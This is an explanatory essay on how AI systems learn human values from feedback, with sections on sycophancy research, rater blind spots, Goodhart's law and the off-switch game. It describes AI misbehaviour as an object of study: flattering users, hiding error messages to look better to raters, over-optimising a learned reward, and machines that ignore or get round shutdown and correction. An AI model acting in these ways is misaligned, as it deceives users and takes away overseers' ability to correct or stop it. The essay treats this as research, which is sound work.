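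These figures do not rule out that a learner could also pick up flattery from unbiased raters. If users are usually right, raters will usually be correct to prefer agreement, and the learner may come to favour agreement in general. The fault would then lie in how the learner generalises. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on these comparisons, so they did not measure how often this happens.

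Experiments with users are consistent with the early evidence. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic replies 9 per cent higher in quality. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. The ratings cannot settle whether feeling understood is a bias or part of what people want from a conversation, because that is a normative question.

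In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one language model four sets of instructions. When a simulated user pressed it to accept wrong answers, its accuracy was 81.9 per cent with instructions to put accuracy first, 59.6 per cent with no special instructions, and 8.7 per cent with instructions to flatter strongly. In two studies with 398 people in total, participants found the most accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but the flattering versions did not score significantly higher than the ordinary one. People may dislike contradiction more than they enjoy extra praise. If so, a model of humans that includes a fixed bonus for agreement would also be wrong.

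A rater with no taste for agreement can also prefer an agreeable reply because they believe it is true. Sharma and colleagues showed convincing false replies and truthful explanations to crowdworkers who could not look anything up. The workers usually chose the truthful reply, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to spot. They had not written the questions, so the false replies did not flatter them. They chose wrongly because they could not tell which reply was right. Shapira and colleagues suspect that the problem is worse when people rate answers to their own questions, because a user who holds a false belief will think that a reply agreeing with it is true. The remedy for this kind of error is to inform the rater, whereas a taste for praise would persist in a rater who knew all the facts.

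In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's early diagnosis, attributes this to several changes that each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. One of the changes added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

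Before the release, automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. A few expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions. A trial that measures approval cannot reveal that people approve for the wrong reasons, just as a perfect fit to the commuter's driving could not reveal her habit.

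### What the rater cannot see

Some outputs mislead raters because the raters can't see the important part. In an early experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. They sometimes approved when the hand was only between the camera and the ball, because it looked as if the hand was holding the ball.

Lang and colleagues describe such a rater by a set of beliefs. After seeing an observation o, the rater gives each possible course of events s a probability B(s | o), and judges by the average reward

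looks(o) = Σ B(s | o) × G(s),

where G(s) is the true total reward of s. The choice formula then compares how good two outputs look. Standard RLHF treats the result as a comparison of how good they are, so with unlimited data it learns to reward appearances.

One of their examples is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose the installation works half the time. Success is worth 6 to the user, a failure with a visible error −4, and a failure with a hidden error −6, because the user has to discover the problem alone. The assistant can also skip the installation, which is worth 0. Both skipping and a hidden failure leave an empty log. A trusting rater who sees an empty log puts the chance of a hidden failure at 10 per cent, and a sceptical rater puts it at 90 per cent.

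| What the assistant does | True average value | How it looks to the trusting rater | How it looks to the sceptical rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skips the installation | 0 | −0.6 | −5.4 |
| Installs and shows errors | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Installs and hides errors | 0 | 2.7 | 0.3 |

An assistant trained on the trusting rater's judgements will hide errors, even with no intention to deceive, because hiding them earns the most reward. Too much suspicion can also do harm. In another of their examples, a successful installation produces no message, and a rater who distrusts the lack of one teaches the assistant to print a long log that the user does not want.

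Lang and colleagues prove that a policy trained on appearances must have at least one of these two faults if it is not truly the best policy and the truly best policy does not look the best. Their proof assumes that each course of events always produces the same observation. Either the learned policy looks better than the truly best one and leads the rater to overestimate it more, or it sacrifices real value to avoid looking worse than it is, or both.

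### Modelling what the rater believes

A learner that knew the trusting rater's beliefs could correct for some of this. It would see that an empty log is worth −0.6 to her and know how she arrived at that figure:

0.9 × (value of skipping) + 0.1 × (value of a hidden failure) = −0.6.

The true values, 0 and −6, satisfy this equation, but so do −1 and 3, which would make a hidden failure a good outcome. Lang and colleagues call this remaining uncertainty about the values the *ambiguity*, and show that it can persist even with unlimited comparisons and exact knowledge of the rater's beliefs. A second rater with the same values but the sceptical beliefs would supply another equation, and only the true values satisfy both.

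If there is no ambiguity, a sufficiently small error in the assumed beliefs causes at most a proportional error in the inferred rewards. This result resembles Hong and colleagues' reassuring theorem and has a similar weakness, because the constant of proportionality can be enormous. If the two raters put the chance of a hidden failure at 10 and 11 per cent, their judgements would still determine both values, but a slight mistake about either rater's beliefs could make the inferred values very inaccurate. In four simulated tests, standard RLHF never found the best policy, while a learner that knew the rater's beliefs found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck, because ambiguity remained in that test.

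No researcher could write down a person's probability for every possible course of events. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) therefore describes beliefs using features, such as whether the hand grasped the ball. Given that an approving rater believed the ball was in the hand, the learner can attribute the approval to grasping rather than to what the hand really did.

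They also relax the demand for an exact human model. A model *covers* the true one if it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true one allows. If the covering model leaves no ambiguity, the learner can use it to infer the right rewards without knowing the true model. This is a serious reply to premise 2, since the model of the rater only has to be broad enough, not perfect. But a broader model usually leaves more ambiguity, which researchers have to remove with further assumptions about what people could value.

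Lang and Forré suggest building such a model from the internal features of a large language model. The full model would represent what really happened, and a second version, perhaps prompted to think like a typical human evaluator, would represent what the rater believes. The learner would fit rewards to the second version's features, then apply those rewards to the full model's features. The idea is untested, and it is unclear whether a model that imitates a person's answers also reproduces that person's blind spots internally. Raters would also have to notice every kind of harm at least some of the time, because the learner cannot infer the value of something from feedback if no rater ever believes it has happened.

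### Better-informed raters

People also judge an action by what they expect to happen next. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. A rater who thinks the car drives perfectly will prefer the cliff road. If the car actually makes mistakes, training it on this preference may cause it to drive off the cliff.

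In their human model, a rater scores each action by its long-run value if the agent afterwards behaves as the rater expects. They compare these values with the values the rater would assign under ideal beliefs, which would lead to the best policy that training could produce from the available comparisons. If the rater misjudges one action's value by δ, the trained policy loses at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, this is 10δ. The proof assumes noiseless choices and a policy that can treat each situation separately. When the rater misjudges several actions, they use the largest δ, but a rater can overrate one action and underrate the alternative, so the safe bound is twice as large.

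They tested the theory on a small grid with cliffs, where a simulated agent made some of its moves at random. Simulated raters assumed various rates of random moves when they compared routes. The table gives the average reward after training.

| Random moves the rater assumed | Agent at 0% | Agent at 10% | Agent at 30% | Agent at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
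| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

A correct belief gave the best result for three of the four agents. The fourth, the agent with 10 per cent random moves, did better with a rater who thought it flawless. Some errors made the result slightly worse and others much worse, and a larger error was not always more harmful.

Dandekar and colleagues then asked people to compare pairs of driving videos, one faster and one more cautious. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched neither video. Each group had 46 people after exclusions. Those who had seen the crashes favoured caution more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, the analysis used only answers that people gave with extreme confidence, and neither of these groups differed significantly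 from the third.

The researchers' proposed remedy is unusual because it improves the raters and leaves the learner's model of humans unchanged. Developers would show raters how the agent currently behaves and keep them informed as training goes on. This takes little effort and corrects the raters' false belief directly. The study shows that a video can change people's judgements, but the researchers did not train a car on those judgements to see whether it drove better.

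### Discounting biased judgements

Horter and colleagues leave the raters as they are and change β from one judgement to the next. A language model estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced the rater's choice, and the learner sets

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D))),

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to a half, and k controls how sharply it falls. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, a judgement with D = 0.2 gets a β of 0.95, and one with D = 0.9 gets 0.02.

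Suppose three raters choose a biased answer and a fourth chooses the correct one. With β = 1 for every rater, the learner infers that the biased answer is better by 1.1. If the language model assigns D = 0.9 to the first three and D = 0.2 to the fourth, the learner infers that the correct answer is better by 3.7. Changing β for everybody at once would only rescale the gap, not reverse it.

The main test used about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases, and three-quarters of the labels favoured the biased answer. The model answered correctly 42.4 per cent of the time before training, about 1.7 per cent after training with a fixed β, and 67.6 per cent after training with the varying β. When five-sixths of the labels favoured the biased answer, the model trained with the varying β still scored 53.5 per cent.

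These gains are large, but Horter and colleagues simulated the biased labels instead of collecting them from people. They also used the questions' known right answers to choose θ and k, and 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct the judging model. The gains depended on how well that model recognised each bias. Compared with a fixed β, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for biases that the model recognised more than 85 per cent of the time, but hardly changed for those it could barely recognise.

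The method therefore still relies on a model of humans, but that model is now in the judge, which has to decide what counts as a mistake. This is fairly safe for errors in probability, where people can check the answer. It is much less safe for something like a rater's preference for a gentle reply, because if the judge treats that preference as a bias, the learner will discard a real value.

### What language models already know

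If a language model can recognise a human bias, it may already understand people well enough that developers don't need an explicit model of humans. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, made an influential version of this argument in a 2023 post, *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. Earlier writers on AI risk had stressed how hard it would be to write a function that ranks outcomes as people would. In one illustration, someone wishes for their mother to be out of a burning building, and an explosion throws her out. Barnett observed that GPT-4, when asked, could recognise that nobody wanted this outcome. On this argument, a developer could get something close to such a function by asking a language model, without first working out how people's wants produce their behaviour.

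Critics including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Rob Bensinger, whose colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had made many of the earlier arguments, replied that they had always expected a capable machine to understand human values. They thought the hard part was making it pursue those values. Barnett's point was that people can query a language model's judgements and use them as a training target, which they could not do with knowledge hidden inside an uncooperative machine. He had not claimed that GPT-4 shared human values or that alignment was solved.

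The experiments on flattery support the distinction between knowing and pursuing. The model that Naveed and Fain tested deferred to wrong answers much less often when they told it to put accuracy first. It already had the knowledge, but its ordinary training had not made it use that knowledge reliably. Similarly, the model that scored replies during the training of Anthropic's Claude 2 selected less sycophantic replies when Sharma and colleagues added to its input a conversation in which the user asked for truthful answers.

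Barnett's argument answers part of the objection. A language model provides, without extra work, a rough version of the error model that Christiano thought would be so hard to write by hand. But it learned this from text, so using it still involves the normative assumption behind trusting what people write. Its judgement is also most trustworthy about cases that people have discussed at length, such as burning buildings, and least trustworthy about unfamiliar plans, where it would matter most. Having the function also doesn't settle what happens when another system searches for outcomes that score highly on it.

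### Written principles

Developers can also write down how a model should behave, as Anthropic does in its constitution for Claude models and OpenAI does in its Model Spec. In Anthropic's original method, a language model judges replies against written principles, and its judgements replace some human ratings. The scoring model for Claude 2 used AI judgements of harmlessness and human judgements of helpfulness.

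A principle can rule out flattery even if every rater enjoys it, which is an advantage over inferring all values from choices. But the Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company's first statement on the episode, explains that it taught models to apply the principles partly through thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Interpreting the principles therefore still relied on the old model of humans, in which people's choices reveal their values.

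Replacing the raters with an AI judge does not remove the difficulty, because a person or a model still has to specify what a value requires in practice. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a version of Claude to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for supportiveness penalised replies that challenged the user's position. Those for social harmony told the judge to avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong".

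They then trained a small language model on instructions that emphasised each of 20 values, and separately on instructions that favoured its opposite. The model agreed inappropriately in 39.9 per cent of test cases after the first kind of training, and in 36.9 per cent after the second. The effect was modest, and the researchers had picked these values because they seemed likely to cause trouble. When they chose 20 values at random, emphasising a value increased inappropriate agreement for some values and reduced it for others. Still, emphasising any of the 20 selected values increased it relative to favouring the opposite, and the gap grew during training.

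OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. Models should serve what people value, within firm limits, and treat instructions as ordinarily the clearest sign of it. Because the Spec says "ordinarily", a model needs a view of people to recognise the exceptions. If a user asks for praise of a business plan with a fatal flaw, the model has to judge whether the request reflects what the user wants. To interpret the request, it must separate the user's values from their mistakes, just as it must when learning from behaviour.

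Whoever checks compliance also needs a model of humans. A principle requiring the software assistant to be honest about errors gives the right answer in the case of the hidden messages. But if the trusting rater judges whether the assistant obeyed it, she still sees an empty log and thinks the assistant probably skipped the installation.

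## Acting on values that may be wrong

Better human models, better-informed raters and written principles can reduce the error in a learned reward, but none removes it. According to premise 4, a capable machine that pursues a wrong reward can do great harm. The replies to this premise are proposals for limiting the damage, given that the reward will be somewhat wrong. To judge them, we first need to know how an error in the reward causes regret, which is the true reward a machine loses by acting on the wrong one.

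### Right on 99 journeys out of 100

Suppose a machine learns the values of three routes from 100 of the commuter's journeys. She took a farm track once, on a dry morning, and the machine has no information that the track usually floods.

| Route | Share of recorded journeys | True value | Learned value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 50% | 5 | 5 |
| Village lane | 49% | 0 | 0 |
| Farm track | 1% | −10 | 10 |

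The learned reward is exactly right for 99 per cent of the journeys, and its average error over all of them is 0.01 × 20 = 0.2. But a machine that maximises it takes the track every day, which is 15 worse for her than the motorway. The average error measures accuracy on the routes she took, but the machine picks the route with the highest learned reward, and that reward may be high because it is an overestimate.

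In a single choice like this one,

regret ≤ average error / share of the rarest option in the data.

In this example, the loss can be at most 0.2/0.01 = 20. If only one journey in a million had used the track, an average error of 0.00002 would have allowed the same loss.

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) proved general versions of both halves of this result in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. If the data cover every situation and action, a low enough average error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed level of average error, however low, some datasets still allow high regret. This can happen when a bad policy's situations and actions make up a small enough share of the data, because the learned reward can then be wrong about all of them and still have a low average error.

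The commuter made no mistake in this example. *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists errors in human judgement and errors in how a learned reward generalises as separate obstacles. Even a perfect model of humans would therefore leave some of the problem unsolved.

### Goodhart's law

The harm depends on how strongly the machine optimises. In the idealised version of RLHF described earlier, training multiplies the probability of each option by exp(strength × learned reward). If the machine starts by choosing each route as often as the commuter did, increasing the strength has the following effect.

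| Strength | Journeys on the track | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| 0.25 | 5% | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 18% | 5.6 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 75% | 8.7 | −6.2 |

Mild optimisation helps her, because it mostly moves journeys from the lane to the motorway. Stronger optimisation moves them to the track, and the true reward falls while the learned reward keeps rising. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

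Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for this pattern in small simulated tasks, including mazes, cliff edges and randomly generated environments. For each task they drew a true reward at random, made a series of increasingly inaccurate versions of it, and optimised each version with increasing strength. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments. Because the errors were random, this figure does not estimate how often rewards learned from people would fail, but it shows that the pattern can occur without a specially designed example.

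Their explanation is geometric. Each policy is a point whose coordinates record how often it takes each action in each state, and each reward function is a direction in the same space. Optimising the learned reward moves the policy in that reward's direction. If the angle between the learned and true directions is less than 90 degrees, this also raises the true reward at first. But the possible policies fill a region with flat walls, and a policy that reaches a wall has to turn and move along it. Moving along some walls raises the learned reward but lowers the true one.

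This suggests when the machine should stop. Suppose the learned and true directions are known to differ by at most θ. If the machine's path makes an angle φ with the learned direction, it could make an angle as large as φ + θ with the true one. If φ + θ is more than 90 degrees, the true reward could be falling. The machine should therefore stop once the learned reward is rising at less than sin θ times its steepest possible rate, which is half that rate when θ is 30 degrees.

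The rule prevented the fall in every experiment, but on average it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the environment. This is because it stops as soon as any reward within the allowed angle could start to fall, even if the true reward would have kept rising. If the assumed θ is too small, the rule may give no protection.

A wrong human model makes θ hard to know. Skalse and Abate showed that any error in the discount factor rules out a guaranteed STARC distance below 0.5, which corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. To have a guarantee, a machine would then have to stop when the learned reward rose at less than 87 per cent of its steepest rate. The evidence from language models is more encouraging. According to Karwowski and colleagues, earlier researchers found a milder decline with larger reward models and more training data.

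### Avoiding what the data never covered

A machine can try to work out where its reward is untrustworthy, instead of optimising less everywhere. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) imagine an engineer who writes a reward function for a robot that has to reach a target across dirt and grass. None of her test maps contains lava, so she forgets to penalise it.

The robot treats the reward function she wrote as evidence about what she wants, much as IRL treats behaviour. It assumes that she was more likely to write a given reward function if it led to good behaviour on her test maps. On maps without lava, reward functions that penalise, ignore or favour lava all lead to the same behaviour, so the robot stays uncertain how she values lava.

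This uncertainty protects the robot only if it also plans cautiously. Suppose that crossing the lava saves time worth 1, and that the robot gives equal probability to lava being worth −10, 0 or 10. Lava's average value is 0, so a robot that maximises expected reward will cross. The robot in the paper draws a sample of reward functions and judges each route by the one that scores it lowest. Crossing could score −9, so it goes round.

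In simulation, this robot entered lava much less often than one that took the written reward literally, even when it had only raw sensor readings and no label for lava. Both robots did worse when software had first classified every square as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot headed for lava that the software had mistaken for the target. The cautious robot's inference was harder because it had to use a simple weighting of the raw readings to explain behaviour planned on the software's labels.

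Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the same caution would make the robot avoid an unexpected pot of gold. Excessive caution is tolerable in a robot crossing a map, but it would be a more serious fault in a machine meant to discover new medicines, where every good option is unfamiliar.

The method also relies on a human model, in this case a model of the engineer. The robot has to know which maps she had in mind. If it wrongly believes that she tested it near lava, it will conclude from the missing penalty that she doesn't mind lava. This resembles the robot's mistake about which packets the peanut shopper had noticed. The rewards the robot considers must also include one close to the true reward. If it described terrain only by colour values, for instance, perhaps no simple weighting of them would express what she wants.

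### Asking about the right thing

A robot that can identify what it is unsure about can ask people for help. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), people teach a robot arm to carry a mug of coffee across a table. They may keep the mug upright every time but move it past a laptop at varying distances. These demonstrations don't show whether they don't care about the laptop or were concentrating on the mug.

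The method assumes that if a feature hardly varies between demonstrations, the person was probably controlling it, and if it varies a lot, they may have neglected it. A language model first removes features that are unlikely to matter. The robot then tells the person which feature they seem to have neglected and asks for more demonstrations. The learner gives each feature its own β, which is high for features the person was probably paying attention to and low for the rest.

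Twelve people tried three versions of the request on a real robot. After the robot named the feature it was unsure about, their new demonstrations raised the score of the learned reward by 0.021, on a scale where 1 is the whole range of possible results. The new demonstrations lowered the score by 0.018 when the robot gave no guidance, and by 0.016 when it only showed them what it would currently do.

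Most of the benefit seems to have come from the human model. When the learner treated all demonstrations alike, even the ones given after an explanation made the reward worse, by 0.017. When it assumed in all three versions that people had attended to the neglected feature, the versions no longer differed by a statistically significant amount. But that assumption is reasonable only if somebody has told people what to attend to. The explanation helped by making people behave more as the model assumed, which is easier than building a model that fits whatever people do.

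In a follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot shows people two motions and asks which they prefer. It starts from what the first demonstrations taught it about the features people attended to, and discards what they seemed to imply about the neglected ones. In simulation, the reward it had learned after five questions was 13 per cent better than the standard method's. In a study with 12 people, this starting point and an explanation of what to focus on both improved the learned reward, and each helped more when combined with the other. But in some simulations, explanations that kept pointing to one feature eventually limited what the robot learned, because they taught it nothing more about how to trade that feature against the others.

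In both studies with people, the researchers gave the robot the correct list of neglected features. In simulation, a robot that wrongly put a well-taught feature on the list threw away good information and needed several questions to recover.

The opposite mistake may matter more. If the commuter turns into the village lane every morning out of habit, her choice of road never varies. A robot using this method would therefore conclude that she was paying close attention to the choice, and would not ask her about it.

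### The off switch

A machine can also propose a plan and let a person stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when a machine whose goal is to maximise a person's reward would do this. The machine can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait while the person decides whether to switch the machine off.

Suppose the plan is worth either 10 or −10 to the person, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the plan is good, acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If it waits for someone who always decides correctly, a good plan goes ahead and a bad one does not, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average.

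| Chance that the plan is good | Act at once | Wait for a person who never errs | Wait for a person who errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8.5 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person never errs, waiting is at least as good as acting, whatever the robot believes about the plan's value, and strictly better unless the robot is certain. The robot needs no special rule about off switches, because the person's decision gives it information about what the person wants.

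If the person sometimes makes mistakes, the robot in this example waits only if it estimates that the person is less likely to be wrong than it is. When it is 99 per cent confident, it puts its own chance of error at 1 per cent and the person's at 5 per cent, so it acts. This can be the right decision. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the child switch it off.

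When the robot's belief about the plan's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the next best option is

σ² × (how strongly the person's decision responds to the plan's value) − |μ| × (probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess).

The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how rational the person is. The second is how much value would be lost to interruptions if they happened at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the assumptions of a bell curve and Boltzmann-like mistakes, and shows that five summary statistics determine the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, also find that a machine facing a person of limited rationality will leave its off switch alone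 only if it is uncertain about what the person wants.

Designers cannot simply make the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot that is uncertain about everything cannot choose a useful plan to propose. The loss grows with the number of plans it could choose from.

The machine uses its human model to estimate both its own reliability and the person's. A learner that watches the commuter at the fork, and whose model leaves out habit, eventually becomes sure that the lane is better by 0.5. Suppose it announces each morning that it will take the lane, and her habit affects her answer as it affects her driving. On 38 per cent of mornings she will stop it and ask for the motorway. She is right every time, but the learner expects slips at exactly this rate and counts each request as one, so it calculates that it should stop asking her.

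### When obedience is better than inference

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that acts on the preferences it has inferred from all the orders so far. A person gives one order at each step. If the second robot's model of the person is correct, it does at least as well as the obedient robot on average, and better if the person sometimes gives a poor order. As it learns, it obeys only the orders that really are best.

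They then gave the robot a wrong model. An error in β did no harm to a robot that used maximum likelihood, since it only rescaled the inferred reward. The same error could mislead a Bayesian robot, because β also determines how much weight the robot gives the orders relative to its initial beliefs.

Leaving out something the person cares about was more serious. Suppose the robot thinks the commuter cares only about time, and she orders it to take a scenic road that lasts 30 minutes, when others take 20 and 40. The 20-minute road is best if she wants to save time, and the 40-minute road is best if she likes long drives. The 30-minute road is never the single best choice, whatever weight the robot thinks she puts on time, so it will disobey her however often she repeats the order.

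In simulations, robots whose models of human values lacked relevant features disobeyed more than they should have, and sometimes did worse than an obedient robot would have. Robots whose models included irrelevant extra features erred towards obedience but eventually learned to do as well as possible. This supports the advice of Freedman and colleagues, and of Lang and Forré, to choose a human model that is too broad over one that is too narrow.

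The scenic road example also suggests a way to detect the error. After a single order, a maximum-likelihood robot should almost always agree with it, because some reward function will usually make that order the best choice. Milli and colleagues therefore had the robot obey its first ten orders while checking, for each one, whether a robot that had seen only that order would have agreed. If such a robot would often have disagreed, the real robot probably lacks a feature and should keep obeying. In simulation, this method protected robots with missing features and did not make the others perform worse in the long run.

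The test detects orders that no reward in the model can explain. It would miss the commuter's habit, because a preference for the lane explains her orders. A robot could pass the test and then overrule her whenever she asked for the motorway.

### Errors that remove the reason to defer

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a machine can be uncertain about what a person wants and still have no reason to listen to them. In one example, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky action worth 2 if θ = 0 and −50 if θ = 1. The two values of θ are equally likely, and only the person knows which is correct.

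In one case in ten, a programming error flips a sign and the robot calculates 2 + 52θ instead. It still doesn't know θ, but it now expects the risky action to be worth either 2 or 54. Both are better than the safe action and better than shutting down, which is worth 0. Nothing the person does can change the robot's decision, because orders only give it information about θ, which no longer affects its choice.

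The sign error coincides with θ = 1 in 5 per cent of cases. The person loses 50 in each of these, which lowers the average result by 2.5. The rest of the game can add at most 2, so whatever orders the person gives, they do worse on average than by never using the robot. Adding an off switch does not help if the robot decides whether to obey it. If the robot has a built-in rule to shut down on command, the person can order the safe action, switch off any robot that does something else, and earn 0.9 on average. But a faulty robot will get round the switch before anyone presses it if it can.

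The theorems about the off-switch game do not cover this robot, because they assume that its beliefs about the person's reward are correct. Carey notes that an error in the robot's initial beliefs can do the same damage, and that an error in its discount rate can cause related problems. A shutdown button is meant to work when everything else has failed, so Carey wants it to depend on as little as possible, perhaps on one small piece of verified code. That seems right for machines that people can safely stop at any time. A car on a motorway would need a more careful rule, and it should still ignore shutdown commands from a toddler.

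A machine can also resolve its uncertainty and stop deferring to people. In the off-switch game, the robot waits because it can learn something from the person's decision. If it could learn the same thing from the person's past behaviour, it could disable the switch, study that behaviour and then decide for itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls it the problem of fully updated deference. A machine that defers because people know more than it does about its goal would do even better to learn what they know and then stop deferring.

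A defender could answer that a machine no longer needs correcting once it has learned everything about what people want. That is true if the correct reward was among the possibilities it considered and its model of humans led it to interpret the evidence correctly. Otherwise, it can become certain of the wrong reward, and it will use the same faulty model to interpret people's protests.

A machine may also fail to learn enough from a correction. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) analyses cases in which an action is best under two goals, but one of the goals also allows other actions. In the earlier example, someone who may walk on the grass still takes the pavement half the time. A robot that starts out 99 per cent sure that the grass is allowed will still be 98 per cent sure after seeing a perfectly rational person take the pavement. The paper links this limit on inference to incorrigibility,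 a failure to accept correction.

### Assistance with real people

The off-switch game is a small example of an assistance game, in which a person and a machine share a reward that only the person knows at first. Until recently, researchers had studied such games only in toy worlds with a handful of possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help build houses in a version of Minecraft, where the number of possible goals exceeds 10^400. The assistant cannot see the house plan. It gains a point for each correct change to a block and loses a point for each incorrect one, whether it or the person made the change.

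Training needs a simulated person for the assistant to practise with, and an inaccurate one could produce an assistant that fails with real people. The best simulated people combined imitation of human players with a search for good moves. An assistant trained with a standard method learned to do almost nothing, because most of its early guesses were wrong and reduced its reward. AssistanceZero avoids this by learning to predict the person's actions and the reward separately from deciding what to do. With help from an assistant trained this way, a simulated player completed 80 per cent of an unfamiliar house in 158 actions, compared with 71 per cent in 200 actions alone.

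The assistant also worked with real people, although they did not behave exactly like the simulated ones. Participants needed significantly fewer actions to build a house with its help than alone. They rated it as considerably more helpful than an assistant trained mainly by imitation, and nearly as helpful as an expert human. It also learned from corrections. When it built walls too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant removed the rest.

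This is the best evidence so far that a machine can use an imperfect model of humans and still help real people in a fairly complicated task, but the conditions were favourable. The assistant was given the value of each block and the fact that its partner wanted some particular house, so its possible rewards always included the true one. Players could also see a misplaced block at once and break it. Laidlaw and colleagues hope to extend the method to language models that help with programming, where a test can reveal some mistakes just as quickly. The experiment did not test the case that worries the critics, in which the machine's possible rewards leave out something people care about and nobody notices until the damage is hard to undo.
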